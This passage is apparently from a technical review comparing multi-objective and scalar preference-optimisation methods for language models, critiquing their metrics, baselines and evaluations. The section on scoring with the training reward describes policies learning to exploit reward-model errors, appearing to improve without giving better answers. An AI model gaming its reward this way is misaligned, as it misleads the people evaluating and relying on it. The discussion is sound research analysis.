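A policy lies on the Pareto front if no other policy dominates it. Worst-objective reward is the lowest of a policy's scores, $\min_i s_i(\pi)$.

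Suppose that training could produce three policies:

| Policy | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Worst score | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Cautious | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

None of them dominates another. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and harmlessness $1-w$, the weighted sums are $0.3 + 0.6w$ for Eager, $0.9 - 0.6w$ for Cautious and 0.55 for Balanced. The first two tie at 0.6 when $w = 0.5$, and at any other weight one of them is above 0.6, so no weighted sum selects Balanced. Yet Balanced scores 0.55 on both objectives, while Eager and Cautious each score only 0.3 on their weaker one. On a graph of the two scores, Balanced lies below the straight line from Eager to Cautious, and weighted sums miss such points. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026)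 and *MGDA-DECOUPLED* (Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska, 2026) both give this as a reason to look beyond weighted sums.

A defender of weighted sums can reply that a developer could toss a coin for each prompt to decide whether Eager or Cautious answers. This mixture would average 0.6 on both scores, which dominates Balanced. Since a language model already samples its answers at random, a single model could in principle reproduce the mixture.

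The reply is correct about averages, but it leaves out how scores vary between answers. If each policy gets about the same scores on every prompt, the coin toss never produces an answer that scores 0.6 on both aspects. Half the answers score 0.3 on harmlessness and the other half score 0.3 on helpfulness. Averaging each answer's worst score gives 0.3 for the mixture and 0.55 for Balanced. Balanced loses this advantage if its scores vary widely from prompt to prompt, for example if it is completely safe on 55% of prompts and completely unsafe on the rest. So two papers that both report a "worst" score may measure different things if one averages before taking the minimum and the other averages afterwards.

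### Winning overall and winning on every aspect

Vári-Kakas and colleagues measured both an overall win rate and a win rate for each aspect, and one of their baselines is a truly scalar one. They made separate preference pairs for each of the four UltraFeedback aspects, which gives four DPO losses $\mathcal{L}_1, \dots, \mathcal{L}_4$. Each loss has a gradient, which shows how to change the policy's parameters to reduce that loss. The multiple gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for the update direction $d$ that does the most for whichever aspect benefits least:

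$$\max_{\|d\| \le 1} \; \min_i \; \langle -\nabla \mathcal{L}_i, d \rangle$$

The inner product measures how quickly loss $i$ falls in direction $d$. The MGDA-Decoupled variant divides each of the four gradients by its loss before computing their weights. This gives more weight to the aspects on which the model appears to have the most left to learn.

They compared it with two simpler methods that use the same labels. "Uniform" gives the four losses equal weight. "CDPO" adds up an answer's four scores and runs ordinary DPO on pairs ranked by the total, so the policy learns from one verdict per pair. GPT-4o then compared each policy's answers with the highest-rated answers in UltraFeedback. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google, as wins minus losses in percentage points:

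| | MGDA-Decoupled | Uniform | CDPO | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 16.0 | 14.8 | 14.6 | 13.8 |
| Instruction-following | 6.6 | 5.9 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Honesty | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 5.1 |
| Helpfulness | 19.4 | 19.1 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Truthfulness | 12.2 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 11.3 |

MGDA-Decoupled has the best overall result and dominates Uniform, but it doesn't dominate CDPO, which does better on honesty. CDPO beats the starting model overall but does worse than it on helpfulness and truthfulness. With a second model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, MGDA-Decoupled beats both baselines on all four aspects and leads CDPO by 2.9 points overall.

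Vári-Kakas and colleagues' method dominates Uniform on both models, which they take as a sign that it gets closer to the true Pareto front. However, it leads by only 0.3 to 1.4 points on the individual aspects, and the significance tests compare each method only with the starting model. UltraFeedback's aspects are also highly correlated, so narrow wins on all four are much weaker evidence than four independent wins would be.

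Whether a policy has lost on any aspect also depends on the test prompts. *SPO* (2024), an early method that trains on one preference dimension after another, used safe questions from AlpacaEval to detect needless refusals. Dangerous prompts alone can't reveal this problem, because refusing them is often right, and a policy that refuses everything would look very safe.

Refusals differ in helpfulness and harmlessness, even on dangerous prompts. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* gives the example of a user who wants help with a phishing website. One policy refused and warned of the legal consequences, scoring −5.06 for helpfulness and 18.50 for harmlessness. Another refused but offered help with a legitimate website, scoring 11.81 for helpfulness and 12.31 for harmlessness. Neither answer scores higher on both measures, and a weighted sum favours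 the second unless harmlessness gets more than about 73% of the weight.

### A better worst aspect

The phishing example comes from a test of OGC-DPO, a method for deciding which preference labels to collect. Each label compares two answers on one aspect. OGC-DPO selects labels that are likely to contradict the policy's current preference and add something new to the labels already collected for that aspect. The test compared it with random selection and two earlier methods, ActiveDPO and APO. Every method received 1,800 labels and used the same multi-objective training procedure.

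The tests covered three models on each of three datasets. OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in all nine cases and the highest worst-objective reward in seven. It also had the highest win rate against the starting model in six cases, as judged by GPT-4o. The gains were largest on PKU-SafeRLHF, which has separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. There, Llama-3.2-3B reached a worst-objective reward of 7.66 with OGC-DPO and 5.30 with the best competing method.

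On HelpSteer, which has five aspects, the differences in average reward almost disappeared. With Qwen3.5-9B, the average was 69.55 for OGC-DPO and between 69.41 and 69.46 for the other methods. However, the other methods gained mainly on complexity and verbosity while losing helpfulness or correctness, whereas OGC-DPO improved both helpfulness and correctness. Averaging all five aspects allows gains in complexity and verbosity to offset losses in correctness. Wang, Dong and colleagues avoided this in their "goodness" score for HelpSteer2 by leaving out complexity and verbosity.

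Worst-objective reward doesn't solve this problem. In every HelpSteer example printed in the OGC-DPO paper, complexity has the lowest of the five scores. If that is typical, worst-objective reward on HelpSteer is effectively a complexity score, and a policy could raise it by making simple answers more complicated. With Qwen3.5-9B on HelpSteer, OGC-DPO's worst-objective reward was slightly below APO's (53.03 against 53.10), even though OGC-DPO had the better record on helpfulness and correctness.

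Taking the minimum across aspects also requires their scores to be on comparable scales. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from two different reward models, so a 7 from one may not be as good as a 7 from the other. Adding a constant to one model's scores would leave all its preferences unchanged but could change which aspect scores lowest.

In *MINT*, Tu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) choose training pairs by each reply's worst-scoring aspect. In their main experiment, on emotional-support conversations, a model writes eight candidate replies at each turn, and a judge model scores each from 0 to 1 for practical help and for emotional quality. They rank the replies by the lower of the two scores, take the top reply as chosen and the bottom one as rejected, and train on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

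This rule can swap the chosen and rejected replies in a training pair. If the three policies in the earlier example were candidate replies, ranking them by the sum of their scores would make Balanced the rejected reply, but MINT would make it the chosen one. MINT still scalarises, because the policy is trained on only one preference label per pair, but it uses a minimum instead of a sum.

Tu and colleagues took the lower of each reply's scores for practical help and emotional quality, then averaged these minimums. On 406 turns from held-out conversations, the average rose from 0.37 for the starting model, already trained on human examples, to 0.64 after MINT. Both scores also rose, practical help from 0.53 to 0.72 and emotional quality from 0.47 to 0.71, so the balance improved without lowering either.

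The advantage was smaller when the models held whole conversations with a simulated user. Over ten turns, MINT averaged 0.29 and its starting model 0.15, but the original Llama model, without any of this training, averaged 0.32. In a second experiment, on price negotiations, MINT led the original model by 0.077 on the first turn and by 0.001 over eight turns. Tu and colleagues conclude that the method helps in proportion to how unbalanced the starting model is.

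### A better range of trade-offs

To compare whole sets of policies, researchers often use hypervolume. They pick a reference point $z$ that is worse than every policy on every aspect, and measure how much of the space above it the set covers. For a set $A$ of policies with score vectors $s(\pi)$, where higher scores are better,

$$\text{HV}_z(A) = \text{volume}\,\{\, v : z \le v \le s(\pi) \text{ for some } \pi \in A \,\}$$

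With two aspects, each policy covers a rectangle. If the reference point is (0, 0), Eager and Cautious each cover an area of 0.27 and overlap by 0.09, so together they cover 0.45. Balanced adds a square with sides of 0.25, which brings the total to 0.5125. Balanced therefore increases the hypervolume even though it doesn't have the highest score under any weighted sum.

The size of the improvement depends on the reference point. Adding Balanced raises the total by 14% when the reference point is (0, 0), but by only 2%, from 3.25 to 3.3125, when it is (−1, −1), although the policies are the same.

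*Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports large hypervolume gains for its method, MI-EPO. Like the arithmetic control of Wang, Lin and colleagues, MI-EPO trains one policy to follow weights given in the prompt. The policy writes two answers, a separate reward model picks the better one on each aspect, and the loss is a weighted sum of the DPO losses for each aspect. An additional term pushes the policy's answers to depend more strongly on the requested weights. Without that term, MI-EPO is the same as an earlier method, MO-ODPO.

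| Hypervolume | MI-EPO | MO-ODPO |
|---|---|---|
| Safety task, two aspects | 2.70 | 1.54 |
| Assistant task, two aspects | 1.98 | 1.68 |
| Assistant task, three aspects | 5.84 | 3.12 |

The safety task used a 7-billion-parameter model, 8,000 training examples and 11 weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness at test time. The assistant task used Qwen3-8B and added humour as the third aspect. The gains are 75%, 18% and 87%, but Xie and colleagues don't give the reference point, so the percentages are hard to interpret.

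They also measure how well the answers match the requested weights by multiplying each score by its requested weight, adding up the results and averaging over all answers. On the safety task, MI-EPO scores 1.01 and MO-ODPO scores 0.82. Because this measure is a weighted sum, a separate scalar policy for each weighting would be a natural baseline, but it would need 11 training runs instead of one.

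Chen and colleagues compare ranges by plotting the fronts. Their method, RACO, starts with a weighted sum of the aspects' gradients, using user-supplied weights. It then adds a correction that favours the aspect that would otherwise benefit least, and caps each aspect's share of the correction at that aspect's weight. One baseline, DPO LW, uses the same weighted sum without the correction.

They trained policies at five weightings of quality and conciseness, using 92,858 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. Each pair has one label for the better summary and another for the shorter one. RACO produced the outermost Pareto front with both models. When quality had 80% of the weight, every method improved the quality score of Llama-3.1-8B, but only RACO also improved conciseness.

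The scores in that test measure how strongly a policy prefers the better summary, or the shorter one, in pairs held out of training. In 60% of the dataset's pairs, the better summary is longer. The two scores for such a pair add up to 1, so any gain on one aspect is an equal loss on the other. If a method improves both averages, the net gain must therefore come from pairs where the better summary is also shorter. On those pairs, every weighting of the two aspects ranks the same summary first.

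A better front doesn't guarantee a better win rate. In a second task, on helpfulness and harmlessness, Chen and colleagues again found that RACO offered better trade-offs, but when GPT-5.1 compared its answers with the baselines' answers, several of RACO's win rates were below 50%, with a low of 43%. They attribute this to the judge's instructions, which put harmlessness first, whereas RACO had given up a little harmlessness for a lot of helpfulness.

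RACO's theory also doesn't explain how it could reach the dents that weighted sums miss. Chen and colleagues prove that the method converges to a critical point of the weighted loss, where the gradient is zero. DPO LW minimises the same loss, so RACO's lead probably comes from the path training takes and where it stops. In their small worked example, one aspect has 95% of the weight. After 100 steps, the plain weighted sum has a slightly lower weighted loss than RACO (0.20 against 0.22), but RACO has a lower loss on the minor aspect (2.19 against 2.87).

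### Scoring with the training reward

Several of these studies use the same models to provide the training signal and to evaluate the results. OGC-DPO gets its labels from reward models that later score the trained policies. MINT uses one Llama-3.1-8B judge to choose the training pairs and to grade the results. MI-EPO also appears to use the same reward models for training and evaluation.

Reward models make mistakes, and policies learn to exploit them during training. If a reward model scores confident answers 0.1 too high, a policy trained on those scores will tend to become more confident, and the same reward model will score the change as an improvement. Testing on new prompts doesn't reveal the error, because the reward model makes the same mistake there. When each aspect has its own reward model, each model can add its own error, so a policy may appear to improve on every aspect without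 giving better answers.

The problem is most serious for comparisons with something that didn't learn from the same reward. Tu and colleagues report that MINT's replies score higher than those of human supporters and are better balanced. But the policy, itself a version of Llama-3.1-8B, learned from thousands of scores given by a Llama-3.1-8B judge, while the humans had no such training. MINT also used the headline measure, the lower of two scores, to select its training pairs.

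A comparison is fairer when all the methods learned from the same reward models. It shows which method is best at raising those rewards, which is a reasonable test of a training algorithm, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the answers. OGC-DPO's results include GPT-4o's win rate as a partial check, since GPT-4o had no part in the training. OGC-DPO had the highest average reward in all nine cases but the highest win rate in only six. Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the independent measure is clearly less favourable. MGDA-Decoupled and RACO avoid the most direct form of the problem, because they learned from labels already in their datasets and other models judged the results.

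### Was the baseline a tuned weighted sum?

A multi-dimensional method should have to beat the best scalar method that uses the same information. The natural candidate is a weighted sum of the same aspects, with weights tuned for the evaluation measure. Equal weights may be a poor choice, as HelpSteer's complexity and verbosity scores show.

| Method | Closest scalar-style baseline | Weights of the baseline |
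|---|---|---|
| MGDA-Decoupled | DPO on summed scores; sum of four losses | equal, not tuned |
| RACO | weighted sum of two losses | five settings, the same as for RACO |
| MI-EPO | weighted sum of losses, with weights in the prompt | 11 settings at test time |
| OGC-DPO | none | – |
| MINT | none | – |

How much tuning a scalar baseline needs depends on the claim. If the claim is a higher win rate, the developer should try several weightings on a validation set and keep the one that wins most often. If the claim is a better range of trade-offs, the baseline needs a series of weightings, which RACO's and MI-EPO's baselines have. However, Chen and colleagues also adjusted the strength of RACO's correction for different models, from 0.4 to 0.8, a setting the plain weighted sum doesn't have.

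The baselines for RACO and MI-EPO also don't use scalar labels. They keep a separate preference for each aspect and combine only the losses. If two equally weighted aspects disagree about a pair, the sum of their DPO losses pulls the ratio of the two answers' probabilities towards its value under the reference policy. With a scalar label, the pair would either have one winner or be dropped as a tie. These experiments therefore compare ways of combining several signals and don't show whether several signals are better than one.

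OGC-DPO's experiments don't address that question either, since all the selection methods feed the same multi-objective training procedure. Tu and colleagues could easily have addressed it in MINT. They describe a family of selection rules that runs from the plain average to the minimum, and they stored every candidate's scores so that they could form new pairs without running the judge again. But they report results only for the minimum. Since MINT raised both scores by a wide margin, pairs chosen by the average might have done so too.

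Of the five, only MGDA-Decoupled is compared with a baseline that learns from one verdict per pair, based on the same aspect scores. It beat that baseline overall on both models, by 1.4 and 2.9 points, but the baseline summed the scores using untuned weights.

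## How do offline methods with several dimensions score against scalar ones?

Offline methods such as DPO learn from answers collected before training, whereas in online reinforcement learning the policy writes new answers as it learns. The papers on 2D-DPO, AMoPO and λ-DPO, three offline methods with several dimensions, compare them directly with DPO and other scalar methods. All three score higher on average, but each changes more than the number of dimensions. Only the papers on 2D-DPO and λ-DPO vary the aspects while keeping the rest of the method fixed, and the gain in those comparisons is about half a point.

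### A score for every sentence

2D-DPO, from October 2024, was an early and explicit attempt to show that more dimensions give better benchmark scores. Li, He and colleagues built its training data, HelpSteer-2D, from the prompts and answers of HelpSteer2, splitting each answer into sentences with special rules for code and tables. GPT-4o then scored every sentence from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, safety, completeness and clarity, with a separate prompt for each aspect so that one score wouldn't influence another. Later sentences tend to score higher on completeness, because the answer has covered more of the request by then, and lower on clarity, because it has become longer and more repetitive.

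Five people checked the labels on 500 examples and decided by majority vote whether each label was wrong. The share of labels they accepted ranged from 85% for completeness to 99% for safety. This is a fairly lenient test, because approving an existing score is easier than arriving at the same score independently.

The safety labels hardly vary. Li, He and colleagues report that 99.6% of sentences in chosen answers and 98.5% in rejected answers got the top safety score, so in practice the signal has four aspects. Correctness separates chosen from rejected answers better, with top scores for 79% of sentences in chosen answers and 66% in rejected ones.

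### From sentence scores to a loss

A language model's probability for an answer is the product of its probabilities for each token, so the DPO score $s_\theta(x,y)$ is a sum over tokens and can be split by sentence. The part that belongs to sentence $k$ is

$$u_k = \beta \sum_{t \in k} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_t$ is a token and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the answer. DPO adds up the $u_k$ of an answer with equal weight. 2D-DPO first reduces the five aspect scores of each sentence to one:

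$$r_k = 0.3\,\text{helpfulness} + 0.4\,\text{correctness} + 0.1\,\text{safety} + 0.1\,\text{completeness} + 0.1\,\text{clarity}$$

It then counts the sentences in each answer and calls the smaller number $N$. From the chosen answer it takes the $N$ sentences with the highest scores, and from the rejected answer the $N$ with the lowest. It pairs the best chosen sentence with the worst rejected one, the second best with the second worst, and so on. Each pair contributes its own DPO-like term:

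$$\ell_{\text{2D}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r_{w,k}\, u_{w,k} - r_{l,k}\, u_{l,k}\big)$$

Li, He and colleagues also test a version called 1D-DPO, which uses the same loss but sets $r_k$ to the helpfulness score alone.

Suppose the chosen answer has three sentences, scored 3.8, 3.2 and 2.0, and the rejected answer has two, scored 1.0 and 3.0. The loss pairs 3.8 with 1.0 and 3.2 with 3.0. It leaves out the chosen answer's third sentence, whereas DPO would raise that sentence's probability along with the rest of the answer.

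The published code weakens the weighting. It rescales the sentence scores to lie between 1 and 2, then divides them by their average over the selected sentences, which keeps the overall strength close to that of ordinary DPO. In the example, the weights become 1.04 and 0.96 for the chosen sentences, and 0.83 and 1.17 for the rejected ones.

Among the sentences kept from a rejected answer, those with higher scores get larger weights, so at the start of training the loss pushes the sentence that scored 3.0 down 1.4 times as hard as the one that scored 1.0. This contradicts the claim by Li, He and colleagues that the loss concentrates on the poor parts of a rejected answer and spares the better ones, although dropping the best sentences of a longer rejected answer does have that effect.

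The code also treats neighbouring sentences with identical scores as one segment. If the scores don't vary within either answer, each answer is a single segment and the loss is the same as DPO's.

### What segments and aspects each add

Li, He and colleagues trained every method on the same prompts and answers and used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. They compared 2D-DPO with five scalar methods, including DPO and SimPO, and with TDPO, which controls how far each token's probability may drift from the reference policy. 2D-DPO scored best on all three benchmarks with both main models.

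| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2-7B-Instruct** | 25.1 | 30.7 | 7.31 |
| with DPO | 29.4 | 29.1 | 7.28 |
| with SimPO | 29.0 | 29.9 | 7.28 |
| with 1D-DPO | 29.8 | 31.1 | 7.31 |
| with 2D-DPO | 30.3 | 31.5 | 7.43 |
| **Llama-3-8B-Instruct** | 25.4 | 27.1 | 7.25 |
| with DPO | 25.9 | 31.7 | 7.20 |
| with SimPO | 26.3 | 31.6 | 7.33 |
| with 1D-DPO | 26.7 | 31.8 | 7.34 |
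| with 2D-DPO | 27.0 | 32.1 | 7.44 |

The gain over DPO has two parts. Going from DPO to 1D-DPO adds sentence scores, and going from 1D-DPO to 2D-DPO adds the other four aspects:

| | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segments, Qwen2 | +0.4 | +2.0 | +0.03 |
| Aspects, Qwen2 | +0.5 | +0.4 | +0.12 |
| Segments, Llama-3 | +0.8 | +0.1 | +0.14 |
| Aspects, Llama-3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.10 |

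The aspects help in all six comparisons, though the Arena-Hard gains are well within the reported confidence intervals of about two points either way. Answer length doesn't explain the advantage over DPO. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2's answers averaged 1,994 characters with 2D-DPO and 1,996 with DPO, and Llama-3's averaged 1,884 and 1,883.

The comparison of 2D-DPO with 1D-DPO is the better controlled of the two, because both use the same loss and the same GPT-4o labelling scheme. It tests whether a weighted mix of five labels is a better sentence score than helpfulness alone. Since the loss receives one number per sentence in both cases, the comparison doesn't test whether keeping aspects separate helps. Li, He and colleagues also didn't train a version with five aspect scores for the whole answer and no sentence scores, so their results don't show how much aspect scores help without sentence-level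 scoring.

1D-DPO adds GPT-4o's helpfulness scores to DPO, but it also drops some sentences and compares the rest in pairs. A run with the same sentence pairing but randomly shuffled scores would show how much of 1D-DPO's gain over DPO depends on the scores being right.

Such a control matters because weighting some tokens in an answer more than others can raise benchmark scores without extra labels. *Earlier Tokens Contribute More* (2025) tests a variant of DPO that gives more weight to tokens near the start of an answer. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, ordinary DPO scored 27.7 on Arena-Hard, while the variant scored between 35.1 and 40.0, depending on how quickly the weights declined. The variant's answers were also longer (636 tokens at the best setting, against 546 for DPO), so part of the gain may come from length.

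The published version of 2D-DPO adds a third starting model, Llama-3-8B-SFT, which had been trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. 2D-DPO had a larger advantage over DPO on this model. Arena-Hard rose from 3.0 to 3.7 with DPO and to 6.9 with 2D-DPO, and length-controlled AlpacaEval rose from 5.8 to 8.1 with DPO and to 10.9 with 2D-DPO. Li, He and colleagues suggest that models with extensive earlier training have less left to gain. This is the strongest result for 2D-DPO, and the only one where its Arena-Hard interval doesn't overlap with DPO's. But there is no 1D-DPO run for this model, so the gain could come entirely from the segments.

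Li, He and colleagues also had the trained Qwen2 policies answer the AlpacaEval prompts and scored the answers on each aspect, using the same instructions as for the training labels. 2D-DPO did best on all five aspects, but the methods barely differed on safety and correctness. The small difference on safety is unsurprising because the safety labels vary so little. Correctness, however, had the largest weight in the training signal, so it should be among the aspects that improved most if the aspect scores worked as intended. Li, He and colleagues explain the small difference on correctness by saying that Qwen2 was already close to its limit there.

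### Sensitivity to the training set-up

Li, He and colleagues set $\beta$, which holds the policy near the reference, to 0.2 for all methods. They also tried four other values for 2D-DPO with Qwen2:

| $\beta$ | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.2 | 30.5 | 7.30 |
| 0.2 | 30.3 | 31.5 | 7.43 |
| 0.5 | 27.4 | 29.6 | 7.28 |
| 0.7 | 28.6 | 28.2 | 7.24 |
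| 1.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 | 7.21 |

2D-DPO's Arena-Hard score varies by 2.9 points with $\beta$, about three times its lead over DPO. At every tested $\beta$ other than 0.2, 2D-DPO scores lower on Arena-Hard than DPO did at 0.2, and lower on the other two benchmarks than Qwen2 did before training. DPO might score higher at another $\beta$, but there is no table of its scores at other values.

Scalar DPO's results vary widely between studies. In *AlphaDPO* (2024), a study of another DPO variant, ordinary DPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 22.4 to 31.2 on Arena-Hard and from 24.0 to 40.2 on length-controlled AlpacaEval. In the 2D-DPO experiments, it raised the same model by only 0.5 and 4.6 points respectively. This suggests that the scalar baseline in the 2D-DPO paper was far from the best that DPO can do with this model, but the two studies used different set-ups, so the figures don't show that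 scalar DPO is better than 2D-DPO.

Li, He and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict the sentence scores and used it to label new answers from the policy. They ran three rounds of 2D-DPO on Qwen2, each with 1,000 prompts and four answers per prompt. The Arena-Hard score rose to 28.3 after the first round, 29.8 after the second and 30.7 after the third, slightly above the 30.3 from training with the original labels. They didn't run a scalar method through the same rounds, so the new answers alone might have produced a similar rise.

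The 2D-DPO paper lists three limitations. It compares 2D-DPO with only one outside method that it classes as 1-dimensional (TDPO), doesn't check whether training harmed basic abilities such as general knowledge, and tests only models of about 7 billion parameters.

### A rerun with the opposite result

In *Inducing Robustness in a 2-dimensional Direct Preference Optimisation Paradigm*, Shashidhar, Ritik and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia 6.9B, an older open model, on HelpSteer-2D with DPO and with 2D-DPO. DPO reached a "win rate" of 58.9% and 2D-DPO reached 43.3%. The paper's appendix defines the win rate as the share of test prompts for which the model correctly distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one, so guessing would give 50%. This differs from the usual meaning, since no judge compared answers.

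The result conflicts with one in the original 2D-DPO paper. Li, He and colleagues measured how often each policy's implicit reward was higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one during training, and found 2D-DPO ahead of DPO. The result doesn't contradict 2D-DPO's benchmark scores, since a policy can rank given pairs badly and still write good answers.

Differences in the models or the implementation may explain the conflict. Shashidhar and colleagues describe sentence weights from 0 to 4 and don't mention the rescaling in the original code. With unscaled weights, a rejected sentence that scored 0 contributes nothing to the loss, so the policy doesn't learn to avoid it.

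Shashidhar and colleagues were mainly interested in label noise. When they shifted the sentence scores in the evaluation data to narrow the gap between chosen and rejected answers, 2D-DPO fell to 37.2%. Their noise-resistant variant reached 45.6%, still well below ordinary DPO on clean data. They call 2D-DPO's performance satisfactory and don't discuss why it trails DPO.

### Aspect scores in the prompt

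*AMoPO* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) scores whole answers rather than individual sentences. It uses HelpSteer2 with scores for helpfulness, correctness and instruction-following. GPT-4o scored the instruction-following aspect. The method builds on SimPO, which uses the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the reward and has no reference policy.

AMoPO writes an aspect and its score into the prompt. Each prompt $x$ thus becomes three prompts $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, and the loss is a weighted sum of three SimPO-like terms:

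$$\ell_{\text{AMoPO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{3} \alpha_k \log \sigma\big(v_k(y_w) - v_k(y_l)\big), \qquad v_k(y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x_k)$$

Here $v_k(y)$ is the reward of answer $y$ under prompt $x_k$, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $\alpha_k$ is the weight of aspect $k$. The chosen answer $y_w$ is the same in all three terms, so the correctness term favours it even if the rejected answer was more correct. The aspect scores give the policy extra information in the prompt but never reverse a preference.

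AMoPO draws the weights at random during training. Each $\alpha_k$ comes from a normal distribution whose mean and variance match those of the model's token probabilities under prompt $x_k$, so aspects on which the model is more confident tend to get more weight. AMoPO then rescales the three weights to add up to 1. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the weights usually stay fairly even. For example, draws of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 become 44%, 32% and 24%.

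The next table gives the results for two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, with GPT-4o as the judge. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates without length control. For both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, GPT-4o was told only to pick the better of two answers, so the scores aren't comparable with those in the 2D-DPO paper.

| | AlpacaEval, 7B | AlpacaEval, 14B | Arena-Hard, 7B | Arena-Hard, 14B | MT-Bench, 7B | MT-Bench, 14B |
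|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.2 | – | 52.2 | – | 8.40 | – |
| *Scalar methods* | | | | | | |
| DPO | 41.5 | 56.4 | 56.4 | 66.8 | 8.58 | 8.77 |
| ORPO | 13.1 | 18.8 | 27.4 | 34.2 | 7.92 | 8.07 |
| SimPO | 56.1 | 58.6 | 64.2 | 67.8 | 8.50 | 8.90 |
| Cal-DPO | 41.7 | 52.8 | 55.4 | 65.8 | 8.60 | 8.68 |
| *Several aspects* | | | | | | |
| CPO | 52.0 | 59.0 | 62.0 | 69.4 | 8.43 | 8.8 |
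| SPO | 41.2 | 55.9 | 60.4 | 71.2 | 8.58 | 8.8 |
| MODPO | 52.8 | 55.7 | 63.4 | 68.8 | 8.57 | 8.72 |
| AMoPO | 58.5 | 63.9 | 64.4 | 73.4 | 8.63 | 9.0 |
| *Variants of AMoPO* | | | | | | |
| Equal weights | 57.6 | 63.6 | 65.2 | 72.8 | 8.44 | 8.97 |
| No length normalisation | 40.5 | 50.3 | 62.0 | 72.0 | 8.27 | 8.7 |
| With a reference model | 43.4 | 58.5 | 60.0 | 65.6 | 8.55 | 8.74 |

The paper's abstract reports that AMoPO outperforms the best existing methods by 28.5%. This figure is the average of 14 relative improvements, one over each of seven baselines on each of the 7B and 14B models. The two improvements over ORPO are 163.5% and 122.0%. The 7B model was far worse after ORPO training than before it, which suggests that something went wrong in that run. Without ORPO, the average is 9.5%. Over SimPO, the closest scalar method, AMoPO's average improvement is 2.1% at 7B and 6.1% at 14B.

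Even the comparison with SimPO doesn't isolate the effect of the dimensions. AMoPO also adds text to the prompts and trains on each pair three times per step, once for each aspect. A version with only one aspect in the prompt would be a better control, but Liu, Ruan and colleagues don't report one. The random weights aren't the main source of the gain on these two models, because AMoPO with equal weights also beats SimPO on every benchmark except MT-Bench at 7B.

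At 7B, AMoPO leads SimPO by 2.4 points on AlpacaEval, but other choices in its loss affect the score more. Removing length normalisation lowers it by 18 points, and adding a reference model lowers it by 15.

The other multi-aspect methods also look better or worse depending on the scalar baseline. CPO writes the desired aspect scores into the prompt, SPO trains on one aspect after another, and MODPO adds a reward model's scores to the DPO loss. All three build on DPO and beat it by 2.0 to 7.0 points on Arena-Hard. With the smaller 7B model, however, all three trail SimPO on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, so switching to a better scalar loss helped that model more than adding aspects to DPO did. MODPO also used a reward model trained on other datasets, so its advantage over DPO may partly reflect that extra data.

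In direct comparisons on AlpacaEval prompts, GPT-4o preferred AMoPO's answers to SimPO's 76% of the time at 7B and 81% at 14B. These rates are much higher than the table's results would suggest. At 7B, AMoPO beats the anchor 58.5% of the time and SimPO beats it 56.1% of the time, so under the Bradley–Terry model AMoPO should beat SimPO in only 52% of direct comparisons. At 14B, the expected rate is 56%. Preferences needn't follow that model exactly, but a gap this large needs an explanation. One possibility is that the judge always saw AMoPO's answer in the same position.

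Liu, Ruan and colleagues also asked five people to score answers to 60 prompts. AMoPO averaged 3.49 out of 4 for helpfulness, compared with 3.41 for MODPO and 3.25 for CPO. Its lead over MODPO was smaller on correctness and instruction-following. None of the scored answers came from a scalar method, and the paper's tests of harmlessness, verbosity and truthfulness also compare AMoPO only with other multi-aspect methods.

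The paper also compares random weights with equal weights on two more models. With Qwen2.5-32B, random weights scored 4.0 points higher on AlpacaEval and 3.6 points higher on Arena-Hard. With Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 7.9 and 12.6 points. The weights evidently matter more for some models than others, but without a scalar baseline, we can't tell from these runs whether using several aspects is better than using one.

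### Mixing the rankings of several answers

Ordinary DPO uses only two of UltraFeedback's four answers to each prompt. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing*, use all of them. For each aspect $k$, their method, λ-DPO, has a target $p^{(k)}(y_i \mid x)$ that divides a probability of 1 among the answers, with more for the better ones. It then mixes the targets with weights $\lambda_k$ that add up to 1, and trains the policy to match the mixture:

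$$\ell_{\lambda} = -\sum_{i} \Big(\sum_{k} \lambda_k\, p^{(k)}(y_i \mid x)\Big) \log \frac{e^{s_\theta(x,y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s_\theta(x,y_j)}}$$

Here $s_\theta$ is the same score as in DPO. If there are only two answers and the target puts all its weight on the chosen one, this loss equals the DPO loss.

λ-DPO scalarises before the update, because the policy learns from one mixed target. Suppose the helpfulness target gives two answers 0.7 and 0.3, and the honesty target gives them 0.3 and 0.7. With equal weights, the policy learns that the answers are equally good, and no trace of the disagreement remains.

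Sun, Wang and colleagues suggest varying the weights λ during training so that users can later choose their own trade-off. The loss as printed doesn't allow this, because the policy never receives λ as an input. The loss is also linear in λ, so drawing λ at random has the same effect on average as fixing it at its mean.

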